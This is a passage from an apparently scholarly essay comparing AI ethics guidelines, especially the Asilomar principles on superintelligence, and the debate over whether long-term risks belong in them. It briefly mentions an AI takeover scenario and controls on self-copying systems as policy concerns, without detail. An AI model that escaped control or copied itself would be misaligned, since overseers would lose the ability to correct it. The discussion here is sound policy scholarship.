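"Implausible" is also too vague a word to decide how much attention a risk deserves, because many people would use it for both a one-in-a-billion chance and a one-in-a-thousand chance. If the chance that AI kills all eight billion people is one in a billion, the expected toll is eight deaths, and guideline writers can reasonably leave the risk out. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected toll is eight million.

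Another objection is that worrying about superintelligence distracts people from present harms. Floridi called the worry "a rich-world preoccupation" that made people forget famine, poverty and terrorism. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take a milder view in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They consider long-term risks serious, but think that superintelligence receives "outsized attention" while existing models already need urgent governance.

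Discussion of long-term risk did not crowd other issues out of guideline sets, though it may well do so in newspapers and parliaments, where time is short. Gornet's group found that few documents mentioned AGI, and that most of those mentioned fairness too. Floridi's comparison with famine is also too broad, since by that standard a guideline on targeted advertising is a distraction as well.

Finally, the longer-term principles may be too vague to apply. Mittelstadt argues that commitments such as making AI "fair" are too vague to guide anyone's actions. AI developers have nothing comparable to the licensing boards, ethics committees and precedents that turn principles into daily practice for doctors. On his account, most of the other guidelines are also too vague, so vagueness is not a reason to leave out only the principles on superintelligence.

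In 2017, however, a company that promised privacy could consult data protection law to find out roughly what it had promised, while one that promised "strict safety and control measures" for self-improving systems had no law or standard to consult. Bartosch and colleagues noticed the same gap in principle 5, under which teams should not cut corners on safety standards, because those standards did not yet exist. But their absence was also a reason to call for them, since someone had to do so before they could be written.

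All three arguments are about what organisations should put in their guidelines, but a comparison should report what they did put there, even if the reviewer disagrees with it. Floridi and Cowls had more freedom than a reviewer because they wanted to recommend a short list. However, they also claimed that the list captured all 47 principles, which is a claim about what the documents contain.

### The case for including it

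The best reason for guideline writers to include distant risks is that institutions are slow. Zeng's team wanted long-term planning so that people could prepare. Bartosch and colleagues estimate that international law with real enforcement powers takes decades to develop, so they think work on it should begin at once, even if strong AI is decades away. The risk of regulating the wrong thing is a good argument against writing detailed rules early, but hardly against a general call to prepare. A treaty drafted in 2018, for example, might have been about robots and missed language models altogether.

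Some scholars think guideline writers don't have to choose between present and future harms. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), argue that the two sets of problems are connected and that research on one often helps with the other. Baum proposed that the factions cooperate on making all AI more beneficial, and accepted that emphasising present systems would often help because more people care about them.

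Transparency is an example of the connection. It was the most common theme in the review of 84 documents, where it mostly concerned ordinary systems. Hibbard wanted more of it in the Asilomar list because of a long-term concern that many actions of advanced AI will be "too complex and subtle for people to perceive". Since the same measures can serve both purposes, guidelines don't need a separate principle on superintelligence to cover transparency. They do need one to cover controls on a system that copies itself, because few people would demand such controls unless they had the long-term danger in mind.

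Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four questions: how capable the AI systems are, how far in the future their effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. The answer to one question does not determine the others. Electronic waste from data centres is fairly certain and may still be poisoning soil in a century. The takeover Christiano warns of is extreme and uncertain, but he expects it, if at all, within three years. If he is right, "longer-term issues" is now a misleading heading for Asilomar principles 19 to 23. Reviewers who sort documents into short-term and long-term classes, as Corrêa's group did, would also have trouble classifying his warning.

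Even if superintelligence is a fantasy, comparative scholars have another reason to record the principles on long-term risk, because critics of the list need to know that they are there. Blue and Hogan object to the Asilomar principles largely because of their statements about the far future, but someone who knew the list only from the review of 84 documents would not understand the objection. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) examines the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk, which also requires those claims to be on record.

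### Agreement that hides disagreement

Mittelstadt, writing about the apparent consensus among the 84 initiatives that Jobin and colleagues had reviewed, warned against celebrating principles that "hide deep political and normative disagreement". Philosophers call concepts such as fairness and dignity "essentially contested" because people disagree, sincerely and for good reasons, about what they mean. These disagreements lead to different requirements in practice. A lender might call a system fair because it treats identical applications identically, while a regulator calls it unfair because it rejects one ethnic group twice as often as others. Both can sign a document in favour of fairness because the dispute starts only when someone has to build the system.

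Asilomar principle 23 is especially open to conflicting interpretations because it calls for superintelligence to serve "widely shared ethical ideals". Bartosch and colleagues point out that getting rich, having fun and obeying religious rules to the letter are all widely shared ideals. They estimate that a woman's right to an abortion and the protection of unborn life each have more than a billion supporters. An engineer could not program a machine to serve both. The principle's 90% support at the conference is therefore much stronger evidence that participants accepted its wording than that they wanted the same thing.

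Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, described the difficulty by calling the meeting "a standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity" (quoted in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*). Mittelstadt similarly argues that AI developers come from many disciplines and lack the shared professional culture that doctors have.

The comparisons also hide a kind of disagreement that Mittelstadt did not discuss. In his examples, people use the same word to mean different things. With the longer-term principles, one document rejects a claim that another makes, and the comparison tables leave out both claims. IBM's 2017 principles, for example, dismiss the prospect of AI with independent agency, which is the kind of assumption that Asilomar principle 19 advises against. Both documents favour transparency, so a reviewer can count both towards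 a consensus on it, although they disagree about what kind of technology people are trying to make transparent.

A reviewer could record this disagreement by classifying each document's claims instead of its topics, noting whether it treats AI that surpasses people as likely, possible or unrealistic, or leaves the matter open. IBM's principles would go under "unrealistic", at least for independent agency, and the Asilomar list under "possible". Schiff's group came closest to this approach when they noted that most of the documents that discussed AGI or existential threats played them down.
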